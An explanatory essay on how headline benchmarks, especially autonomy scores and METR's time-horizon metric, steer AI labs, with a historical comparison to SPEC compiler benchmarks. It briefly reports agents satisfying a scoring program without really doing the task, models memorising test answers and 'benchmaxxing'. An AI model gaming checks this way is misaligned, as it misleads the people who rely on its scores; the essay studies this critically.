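# How headline capability metrics steer what frontier AI labs choose to build

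## What do autonomy benchmarks and measures of human uplift each count?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. Outsiders see little of how these companies work, so they judge them largely by the test scores published with each new model. Most of those tests measure what a model can finish alone, and few measure how much faster or better a person works with its help. Some researchers think this choice of measure pushes labs towards building replacements for workers instead of tools for them. Others think the labs would build much the same things whatever anyone measured.

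### Benchmarks and headline metrics

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying, where a groove cut into a surface marked a reference point for heights. In AI, the tasks usually come as a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs, and a metric turns the model's answers into a score, such as the percentage of software bugs it fixed. Once people have chosen the tasks and the rule, a computer can usually run the test without them, so a lab can run it repeatedly while developing a model.

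A lab may publish dozens of scores for one model. A headline metric is the one outsiders use to rank labs or judge progress. It gains that status through attention, which can be partly a matter of luck. Eriksson and colleagues point out that researchers often introduce a benchmark together with a new model, and if the model becomes popular, the benchmark becomes a standard too.

A single score spreads more widely than a table of results because it shows which model is ahead. Unless one model wins every row of a table, readers have to decide how much each row matters, a decision that whoever built the single score has already made for them. The review quotes Gehrmann and colleagues, who call such a ranking "easy and actionable" but think it much more important to know when and why models fail. A good score is also useful in marketing. According to one estimate in the review, OpenAI spent hundreds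 of thousands of dollars on computing for a single high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one index. According to its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), this works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in nominally different fields.

### Autonomy and uplift

An autonomy benchmark scores what an AI system completes without human help. The basic formula is a share:

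autonomy score = tasks passed alone ÷ tasks attempted

Autonomy benchmarks measure what a model does by itself, but they score it in different ways. The evaluation group METR converts passes and failures into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins.

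Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that machine learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system beats a human baseline on its own. More realistic tests tend to keep this convention but set larger tasks. Epoch AI lists MirrorCode, in which a model writes a large software package from scratch, the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, and a café that an AI agent owns and operates. One idea on its list does involve a person, testing whether an AI could talk a less-skilled technician through repairing a broken machine, but Epoch AI only says it would like to see such a test and names no existing benchmark. Meanwhile, its polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

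Uplift is the change in a person's speed, quality or output caused by access to an AI system. For speed, the basic formula is a ratio:

speed-up = time without AI ÷ time with AI

A value of 2 means the person needs half the time, and a value below 1 means the AI slowed them down. Researchers usually measure this by giving a random subset of people access to the AI and comparing them with the rest. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer, since some of these studies find no increase in performance. Organisations also use "uplift" in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for the help that AI might give bad actors with harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the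 next, with no human in the comparison.

*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve tasks together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page of the same name expresses the team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. In this notation, an autonomy benchmark reports f(K, 0), the performance with no human contribution. Uplift is the difference between f(K, L) and f(0, L), the same person's performance with and without the AI. f(K, 0) does not determine f(K, L), so models can rank differently on the two.

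### One task, two models

Two hypothetical models each attempt a task that an expert finishes in 60 minutes. The expert then checks each result and does whatever work remains.

Model A succeeds alone half the time. Checking its work takes 10 minutes, and when it has failed, the expert has to do the task from scratch, which takes 60 minutes. The expected time is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes.

Model B succeeds alone only 30% of the time. Its work takes 5 minutes to check, perhaps because it shows its sources, and even a failed draft halves the remaining work. The expected time is 5 + 0.7 × 30 = 26 minutes.

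| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds alone | 50% | 30% |
| Time to check | 10 min | 5 min |
| Work left after a failure | 60 min | 30 min |
| Expected time with AI | 40 min | 26 min |
| Speed-up | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Model A scores clearly higher on autonomy, and Model B scores clearly higher on uplift. Model A would have to succeed about 73% of the time to help the expert as much as Model B does.

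The example also shows how a metric could influence what a lab builds. Suppose Model B's engineers can either raise its success rate from 30% to 40% or cut the checking time from 5 minutes to 2. Each change saves the expert 3 minutes per task, but only the higher success rate improves the model's score on an autonomy benchmark.

Patwardhan and colleagues did nearly the same arithmetic for GDPval in an appendix. They estimated the expected time with AI as M + R + (1 − w) × H, where M is the model's running time, R the expert's review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert needs unaided. On the 220 tasks they released, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, had a win rate of 39%. Dividing H by M alone makes it 90 times faster than the expert. Once the expert reviews the output and redoes the failures, the speed-up falls to 1.12, or 1.39 if the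 expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The older GPT-4o looked fastest when only running time was counted, with a speed-up of 327, but including review and redone work reduces that to 0.87, which means it would have slowed the expert down. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, quoted in Lijo (2026), *Counting the Bandages*, described models as working "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts".

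The GDPval formula is probably too harsh in treating every lost comparison as a useless draft, as with Model A. When other experts rated the outputs that had lost for GPT-5, they most often called them acceptable but subpar, and about 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic. A person could therefore have used many of the losing drafts, at least in part, which is the reason Model B leads. There is also older evidence that the two kinds of measure can disagree. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who showed that maximising an AI's standalone accuracy can make the human–AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict a very complex model.

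Checking time also limits the speed-up. Lijo points out that even if GPT-5 won every comparison, running the model and reviewing its output would still take more than a quarter of the original time, so the expert could be at most 3.6 times faster. A larger speed-up would require output that is quicker to check or a person who checks less.

When people check a tool's output less, the measured speed-up can mislead as badly as a pass rate, because more errors may get through. The two-model example assumed that the expert catches every failure, but real people miss some. Lijo therefore counts both the time saved and the extra errors missed, and calculates how long each error can take to deal with before the tool stops saving time overall. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03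 = 600 minutes to deal with later.

The AI model that does best alone is also the most helpful once errors are rare enough that a worker can hand over the task without checking the result. In Lijo's model of a worker who checks sensibly, this happens when the error rate is too low for checking to be worth the time. If a mistake takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 to fix and 600 to clean up when missed, that threshold is about 0.85%. Establishing with 95% confidence that an AI model is this reliable on one type of task requires auditing 352 drafts in a row and finding no mistakes.

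### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart first stated Goodhart's law in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks in several countries had adopted monetary measures as targets, and that in most cases the relationship between the measure and inflation then broke down. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

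Chasing a number can achieve something, though people often take Goodhart's law to mean that it can't. For AI labs, it helps to separate three possible results.

*Score gaming* means raising a score without improving the product for its users. Epoch AI describes an extreme form, "benchmaxxing", in which developers prioritise high scores while their models lag at the skills the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Scores can also rise by accident, when test questions end up in the training data. Eriksson and colleagues report a 2023 test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems posted on a competition website before 5 September 2021 but none posted later, apparently because it had memorised the earlier answers.

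*Design distortion* is changing a product to raise its score at a cost to its users. A lab would be doing this if it shipped Model A instead of Model B to rank higher on a leaderboard. In practice, it is more likely to happen with clarifying questions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a good collaborator asks them, while current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers. GDPval, for instance, supplies the full context in the prompt, and the model can't ask anyone questions. Real requests are often vaguer. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A lab could train its model never to ask questions without lowering its score on the standard test, but users who made vague requests would then get confident guesses.

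A higher score can also reflect *real improvement* for users. In the same project, more than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a prompt telling the model to inspect its pages before submitting them. This removed the squares and, together with other formatting fixes, raised the win rate by 5 percentage points.

A score alone doesn't show which of these has happened. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the same problem in hospitals. When reported figures meet a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured care has suffered, whether staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or whether someone has concealed a failure.

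*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a metric as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and proves that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. If large discrepancies are extremely rare, high scorers will mostly be good at the goal too. If the tail is long, so that extreme discrepancies turn up fairly often, the very top scores may mainly reflect the discrepancy. The paper defines a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, and a strong one, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case. The useless, harmful and benign cases correspond roughly to score gaming, design distortion and real improvement. Applying the theorem to an actual benchmark would require knowing how far its scores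 can drift from usefulness, which means measuring usefulness separately.

Design distortion would matter more if labs could not easily reverse it. This could happen through lock-in, where an early lead makes a direction hard to leave, even if another would have been better. If tools, training data and expertise all build up around autonomous agents, a lab might keep building them even after the original benchmark stops mattering.

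### Do metrics direct research or record it?

Haupt and Brynjolfsson say that benchmarks "direct research in the field", and Kulveit and colleagues agree. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab page, Haupt reasons that if researchers measure how well models do human tasks, they will make the models better at those tasks and not at working with people.

The opposite view is that metrics only record a direction set by something else. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that existing economic models treat the direction of technical change as a response to prices or policy, with no role for leaderboards. On this view, labs build agents because businesses will pay for finished work, and autonomy benchmarks became prominent because there were agents to score. The correlation between benchmarks may also support this view. Epoch AI considers whether it arises because labs are working hard on each field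 separately or because models have one general ability, somewhat like IQ in humans. If such an ability exists and also makes models more helpful to people, the choice of metric would matter less, because labs pursuing autonomy would also produce uplift.

If people began to judge labs by uplift, the lab with Model A would start building something like Model B if metrics direct research, but would carry on with Model A and advertise a different number if metrics only record it.

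## How does METR turn an agent's results into a time horizon?

METR's time horizon is the best-known autonomy metric. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring ability in human working time, a unit that could outlast any single test. METR, which wants early warning of dangerous autonomous abilities, plots each model's time horizon against its release date. Journalists and campaigners cite the chart, and investors probably rely on it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips.

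### From tasks to pass rates

METR starts by collecting tasks. Its first suite had 170, of which 97 came from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Another 7 came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems designed to take an expert about eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds. Without them, the suite would have been too hard to score older models.

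Kwa and colleagues give examples of each length. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person 3 seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes 8 hours. A computer program scores every task.

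Next, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the agents, asks them to work quickly, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task's length is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 70. For the first suite, METR used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Some tasks had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's figure instead. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29% in the suite METR used from January 2026.

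METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and keeps it running, and lets it work alone on each task until it finishes or reaches a limit. METR usually repeats each task six to eight times and records each attempt as a pass or a fail. The time the agent takes doesn't affect the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff also look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without really doing the task, and rescore them.

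### The formula

METR now has a human time and a pass rate for every task. For each agent it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so going from 1 minute to 2 counts as the same distance as going from 4 hours to 8. The curve is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

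Here t is the task's length in human time, p is the agent's chance of success, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon, the number on METR's chart. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the fit.

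The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. At p = 80%, the left-hand side is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. Suppose the 50% horizon is 8 hours and the slope is 0.6 per doubling. The 80% horizon is then 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than 8 hours. Since 2 to the power 2.3 is about 5, that makes it 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6 hours. Kwa and colleagues also found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

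Two agents can have the same 50% horizon and differ a lot in reliability. The table compares an agent with a slope of 0.6 to one with a slope of 1.2.

| | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 95% | 99.8% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 86% | 97% |
| Success on 32-hour tasks | 23% | 8% |

The two agents would have the same 50% time horizon, but on one-hour jobs the agent with the steeper curve fails about one time in 37, while the other fails one time in seven. Someone delegating one-hour jobs would much prefer the agent with the steeper curve.

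Agents are more consistent on individual tasks than a 50% chance of success on each would imply, so much of the uncertainty at a 50% horizon is about which task the agent gets. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Three versions of the chart

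In March 2025 the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues scored 13 models released since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months, or grown about 3.3 times a year. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

The models soon began to outgrow the suite. Most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, added longer tasks, dropped some flawed ones and brought the total to 228. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks shared by the two versions, so the new version was only partly a fresh test of the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, put recent growth in time horizons at about 10 times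 a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. Its author expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027.

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version with more open-ended and much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, so the slowdown that the January commentary expected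 had not shown up by November.

For the update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't check. In one task, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and judged none of them good enough to use. Still, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's bar must therefore be somewhat lower than good enough to use.

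In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) had already used a similar test when it assessed Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, as one of its five tasks used a set of rated conceptual arguments.

The evaluation designs clearly improved within a year, so these results don't show a fixed limit on judgment. But there is no doubling time for judgment to compare with the 3.6 months. METR had only a few tasks that tested judgment, and Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Labs can also train models more easily on checkable tasks, because a model can practise on anything a program can grade. The chart may therefore show the kind of work on which AI is improving fastest.

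### What the tasks leave out

METR describes the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate. Each property makes the test fairer or cheaper to run but also removes something that matters in most jobs.

A self-contained task needs no knowledge of the project it comes from. The people METR times are also new to the project, so they take longer than people who know it would. When Kwa and colleagues had both contractors and regular maintainers fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A fix that takes a maintainer 10 minutes could count as a task of 50 minutes to 3 hours. METR suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours.

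Real work also comes with vaguer instructions and messier conditions than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But they had been improving at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, which suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. In later work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the results as a whole instead of using a scoring program.

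The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. According to a METR note on the metric's limits, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes.

According to the same note, a 12-hour horizon means that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours. People often misread this as the time the agent spends working alone, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

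METR's author says that the suite contains no tasks involving repeated interaction with a human. This is the most important omission for the choice between autonomy and uplift. If an AI had a 3-year horizon, the metric would not show whether it could do a 3-year project independently or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

A time horizon can't be directly converted into a speed-up. According to the note, to measure the speed-up, someone would have to record how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

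Data from inside the labs suggest a large gap between performance on METR's suite and performance on ordinary work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google.

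Those multiples are less certain than the direction of the gap. The horizons on the high side of the comparison are estimates based on the models' scores on another index, not METR measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways at once. Still, Kwa and colleagues' findings on context and messiness give reason to expect a gap of this kind.

### Statistical criticisms

The first suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range where many of the leading 2025 models scored. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post and one of the critiques that Nguyen and Fithian cite, makes this shortage its main complaint. With so few tasks, a handful of lucky or well-rehearsed successes could noticeably change a model's score.

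METR's author largely accepts this. The METR note explains that the team preferred quality to quantity and that the number of tasks was fine at first, but that the lack of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem.

Even with the larger suite of 2026, a few tasks could change a model's time horizon substantially. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop of about 40%. Almost all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench problems still in the suite. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The model may just be very good at that sort of problem.

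METR publishes uncertainty intervals for its time horizons, and they are wide. To estimate them, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks and attempts and fits the curve again each time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Intervals get wider for the strongest models because they pass most of the suite, leaving few tasks hard enough to show where their success falls below 50%. No task in that suite took longer than 30 hours.

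METR's author replies that people should take the error bars literally, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The team cares more about the trend. An error that doubles every horizon moves the trend line up without changing its slope.

Later work mostly supports this defence. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent timing error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

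Errors that grow with task length could distort the trend. For example, if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, its recorded times for the hardest tasks would be too short, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this. Human times for most of the longer tasks in the original suite were also estimated, not measured. This concern is greater for the November 2026 update, where Faisal reports that most of the human times are estimates. The doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore probably less reliable than the original 7 months, although such errors can't easily account for the rapid growth.

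Noise in the human times can also inflate the longest time horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about 3 times the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within 4 times. Tasks whose length was overestimated are more likely to appear among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, but METR's analyst stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

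In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, fitting curves instead of a straight line, and found that a typical 30-minute task was barely harder for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold jumps. On tasks held back from the fitting, the curves predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

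The finding mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's overall ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their estimates matched METR's chart almost perfectly. So the chart seems to reflect real software ability, even where the horizons in minutes are misleading.

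METR had already conceded part of the point in March, when its analyst called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for a task's difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship is not guaranteed to stay close to a straight line beyond 30 hours, where METR now needs it to hold.

Under METR's formula, a lab could improve its model and see its 50% time horizon fall. METR's analyst took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success, which made them strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, so it crossed the 50% line at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply and crossed the line earlier.

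METR saw a large effect of this kind only for Opus 4.6, the model nearest the edge of the task suite. Still, the effect means that a lab could have lowered its best agent's measured horizon by making the agent more reliable on short tasks. A simple fix is to give all agents the same slope, so that an extra success can only raise the horizon. METR's analyst found that a shared slope also predicts held-out results better overall, as did Nguyen and Fithian.

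## What happened when computers were judged by one score?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI labs build around the quirks of a metric like METR's. Computer makers competed on published scores decades earlier, and some of their engineers wrote openly about what they did to raise their scores.

In the 1980s, makers of workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists) often advertised speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. MIPS can't fairly compare machines with different instruction sets, because one may need more instructions than another to do the same work. Slater (1992) recounts in *The Trouble with Benchmarks* that the industry then began rating machines relative to an older computer, the VAX 11/780, usually with a small program called Dhrystone. Such scores also depend on the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions.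 Compiler writers soon found ways to speed up Dhrystone that did little for most other programs.

*gcc as benchmark?* (Mashey, 1995) describes a compiler trick that raised scores on the Dhrystone benchmark. Dhrystone spent much of its time copying a string of 30 characters. A compiler for Intel's i860 chip padded the string to 32 characters and copied it with four instructions, which made the score 30–40% higher than expected. The trick works only when the compiler knows the string's length and position in advance, which it doesn't in most programs. A second version of Dhrystone defeated some of these tricks, but Slater found major companies still quoting results from the first version more than five years later because they were higher.

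### SPEC89 and matrix300

A group of computer makers founded SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, to produce a better measure. Its first suite, released in October 1989 and later named SPEC89, had ten programs, including a widely used compiler and a circuit simulator. Four worked mainly with whole numbers ("integer" programs) and six with the fractional numbers common in science ("floating-point" programs).

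Case, in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, explains the scoring. Each program gives a ratio, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the ten ratios:

ratio = time on the VAX 11/780 ÷ time on the tested machine

score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀)^(1/10)

With a geometric mean, a given percentage gain counts the same on every program. Doubling a ratio from 500 to 1,000 helps the score as much as doubling one from 10 to 20. An engineer could raise the score by 26% either by making all ten programs 26% faster or by making one ten times faster, since 10^(1/10) is about 1.26.

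One of the ten programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices, which are grids of numbers. According to a textbook supplement, *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, the program spent 99% of its running time in a single line of code. That made the program ideal for a technique called cache blocking.

A processor reads much faster from its cache, a small store of memory, than from main memory. Multiplying two 300 × 300 matrices uses every number 300 times. Each matrix holds 90,000 numbers, or 720 kilobytes at eight bytes each, but Mashey recalls that a 128-kilobyte cache seemed huge when SPEC89 came out. If the program works through whole rows and columns, the cache has often discarded a number by the time the program needs it again, so the processor has to wait for main memory.

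Blocking divides the matrices into small squares. The program loads two squares that fit in the cache and does all the multiplications that combine them before loading more. With 50 × 50 squares, the processor uses each number it loads in 50 multiplications. Without blocking, a number can be used only once per load in the worst case, so blocking does the same arithmetic with up to 50 times fewer slow reads.

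KAP, from Kuck & Associates, rewrote Fortran programs in this way automatically before the compiler translated them. It made matrix300 at least five times faster according to Case, and up to ten times faster according to Slater. The textbook has measurements for one IBM machine, the Powerstation 550, on which a compiler with blocking made matrix300 more than nine times faster and had essentially no effect on eight of the ten programs. The machine then ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the VAX did, and the other programs between about 30 and 140 times as fast.

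The table shows how much such a gain was worth. The last column is the speed-up for a hypothetical user who runs all ten programs and initially spends equal time on each.

| Gain on matrix300 | Rise in ten-program score | Rise in floating-point score (six programs) | Speed-up for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 17% | 31% | 9% |
| 9 times | 25% | 44% | 10% |
| 10 times | 26% | 47% | 10% |

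The score can rise without limit as the tenth program gets faster, but the user in the last column can never gain more than 11%, because the other nine programs still take as long as before.

In January 1992 SPEC released SPEC92, a new suite of twenty programs that left out matrix300. IBM's top system had scored 160.9 for floating point on the old suite but scored 93.6 on the new one, a drop of 42%. Slater attributes most of the general fall in scores to the removal of matrix300, but SPEC had changed many other programs too.

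In Case's figures, IBM's POWERstation 560 lost 40% in floating point and Sun's SPARCstation 2 lost 17%. Sun's machine is a rough baseline, because Sun had never got as large a boost from matrix300 as its rivals. Relative to it, IBM's machine lost about 28%. Undoing a ninefold gain on one program of six would lower a score by 31%. The 28% and 31% figures are close, which suggests that matrix300 accounts for most of IBM's extra loss, although they come from different IBM models.

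IBM's press releases kept highlighting its combined SPEC89 score of 100.3, while Sun quoted only SPEC92 figures for its new machine. Slater called Sun's choice laudable and added that Sun also looked better on the new suite.

People who knew the matrix300 story well saw it as a compiler advance rather than score gaming. Case called cache blocking "an important improvement in compiler optimization technology" and objected only to the weight that matrix300 had in the score. Mashey, who helped to found SPEC, likewise thought better compilers had overtaken a simple benchmark. Blocking helped anyone who multiplied large matrices, which some customers did a lot. Fast matrix software still depends on it, and matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in today's AI models.

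The compiler change was therefore a real improvement for some users, but the score greatly exaggerated how much it helped most buyers.

There is good evidence that the benchmark hastened the change. The textbook links several companies' decisions to buy or develop special compiler technology for matrix300 to the fact that the program's running time was concentrated in one line. But the benchmark can't have inspired the underlying idea, since Slater describes KAP's methods as supercomputer techniques. Mashey guessed, plausibly, that SPEC had encouraged better compilers more generally, at least compared with the "silliness" around Dhrystone.

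### Tuning the compiler to the suite

SPEC92 spread the floating-point score over fourteen programs, so a tenfold gain on one of them raised the score by 18% instead of 47%. SPEC also stopped publishing a combined score, and the programs now read their input from disk. Previously, matrix300 had contained its own input, which would have let an aggressive compiler skip most of the work.

The integer part of SPEC92 had only six programs, and compiler writers targeted one of them, eqntott, which converts logical equations into truth tables. Mashey complained that they had raised the whole integer score by 20% by optimizing for a few lines of eqntott's code. A gain that large from one program out of six requires that program to run about three times as fast.

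The optimisation resembled a general technique for processing several small numbers at once, which would also suit image processing. But the general version was hard to build, and from what Mashey had seen, compilers were instead recognising code very close to eqntott's. Intel's version contained an error. According to Cliff Click, whom Mashey quotes, Intel's testing missed it because the benchmark's data happened to produce the right answer anyway. This was score gaming, and the evidence that the benchmark caused it is strong, because such a narrow optimisation had little other use.

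By late 1993, vendors were also choosing different compiler settings for each of the twenty programs. One vendor set 18 parameters for a single program. Some new processors were faster at double-precision arithmetic, which uses eight bytes per number, than at single-precision, which uses four, so their makers had the compiler convert single-precision programs to double precision. This raised the score but doubled the memory needed for large data sets, so a customer who copied the setting might have had to buy more memory to keep the speed.

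Of all the SPEC cases, this one comes closest to design distortion, because the faster configuration had a drawback for users. But the setting was optional, and most customers never changed such options, so their machines usually ran slower than advertised.

SPEC added baseline rules to limit the use of "all sorts of esoteric compiler technology" on what was supposed to be a general benchmark. *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92* (Case, 1995) describes the version of these rules used in SPEC95. Each vendor had to publish a baseline score, using no more than four compiler settings and the same ones for every program in a suite, and could publish a tuned score as well. SPEC also dropped eqntott, which the fastest machines finished in about three seconds, and looked for complete applications that ran much longer and would resist special tricks.

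As another safeguard, SPEC forbade vendors from changing the programs' source code. In an online discussion, *Has Sun broken SPECfp2k?*, the IBM engineer John McCalpin (2001) explained a drawback of this rule using swim, a program that simulates shallow water. Swim adds up three large arrays as a check, so that the user can see whether the simulation has gone wrong. In SPEC's 1995 suite, this check ran about once every 800 steps and hardly affected the speed. In the 2000 suite, it ran at every step, and a new line of code kept many compilers from making the program read the arrays in an efficient order. Most of the affected machines ran the program at half speed or less.

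McCalpin, a former professor of ocean modelling, knew that the check didn't need to run so often. If a customer had sent him the program, he would have fixed it and sent it straight back. Since he couldn't edit a benchmark, he spent a lot of time getting IBM's compiler team to add an analysis that could prove the reordering safe. By his account, this cost IBM "immensely more money" than fixing the code would have.

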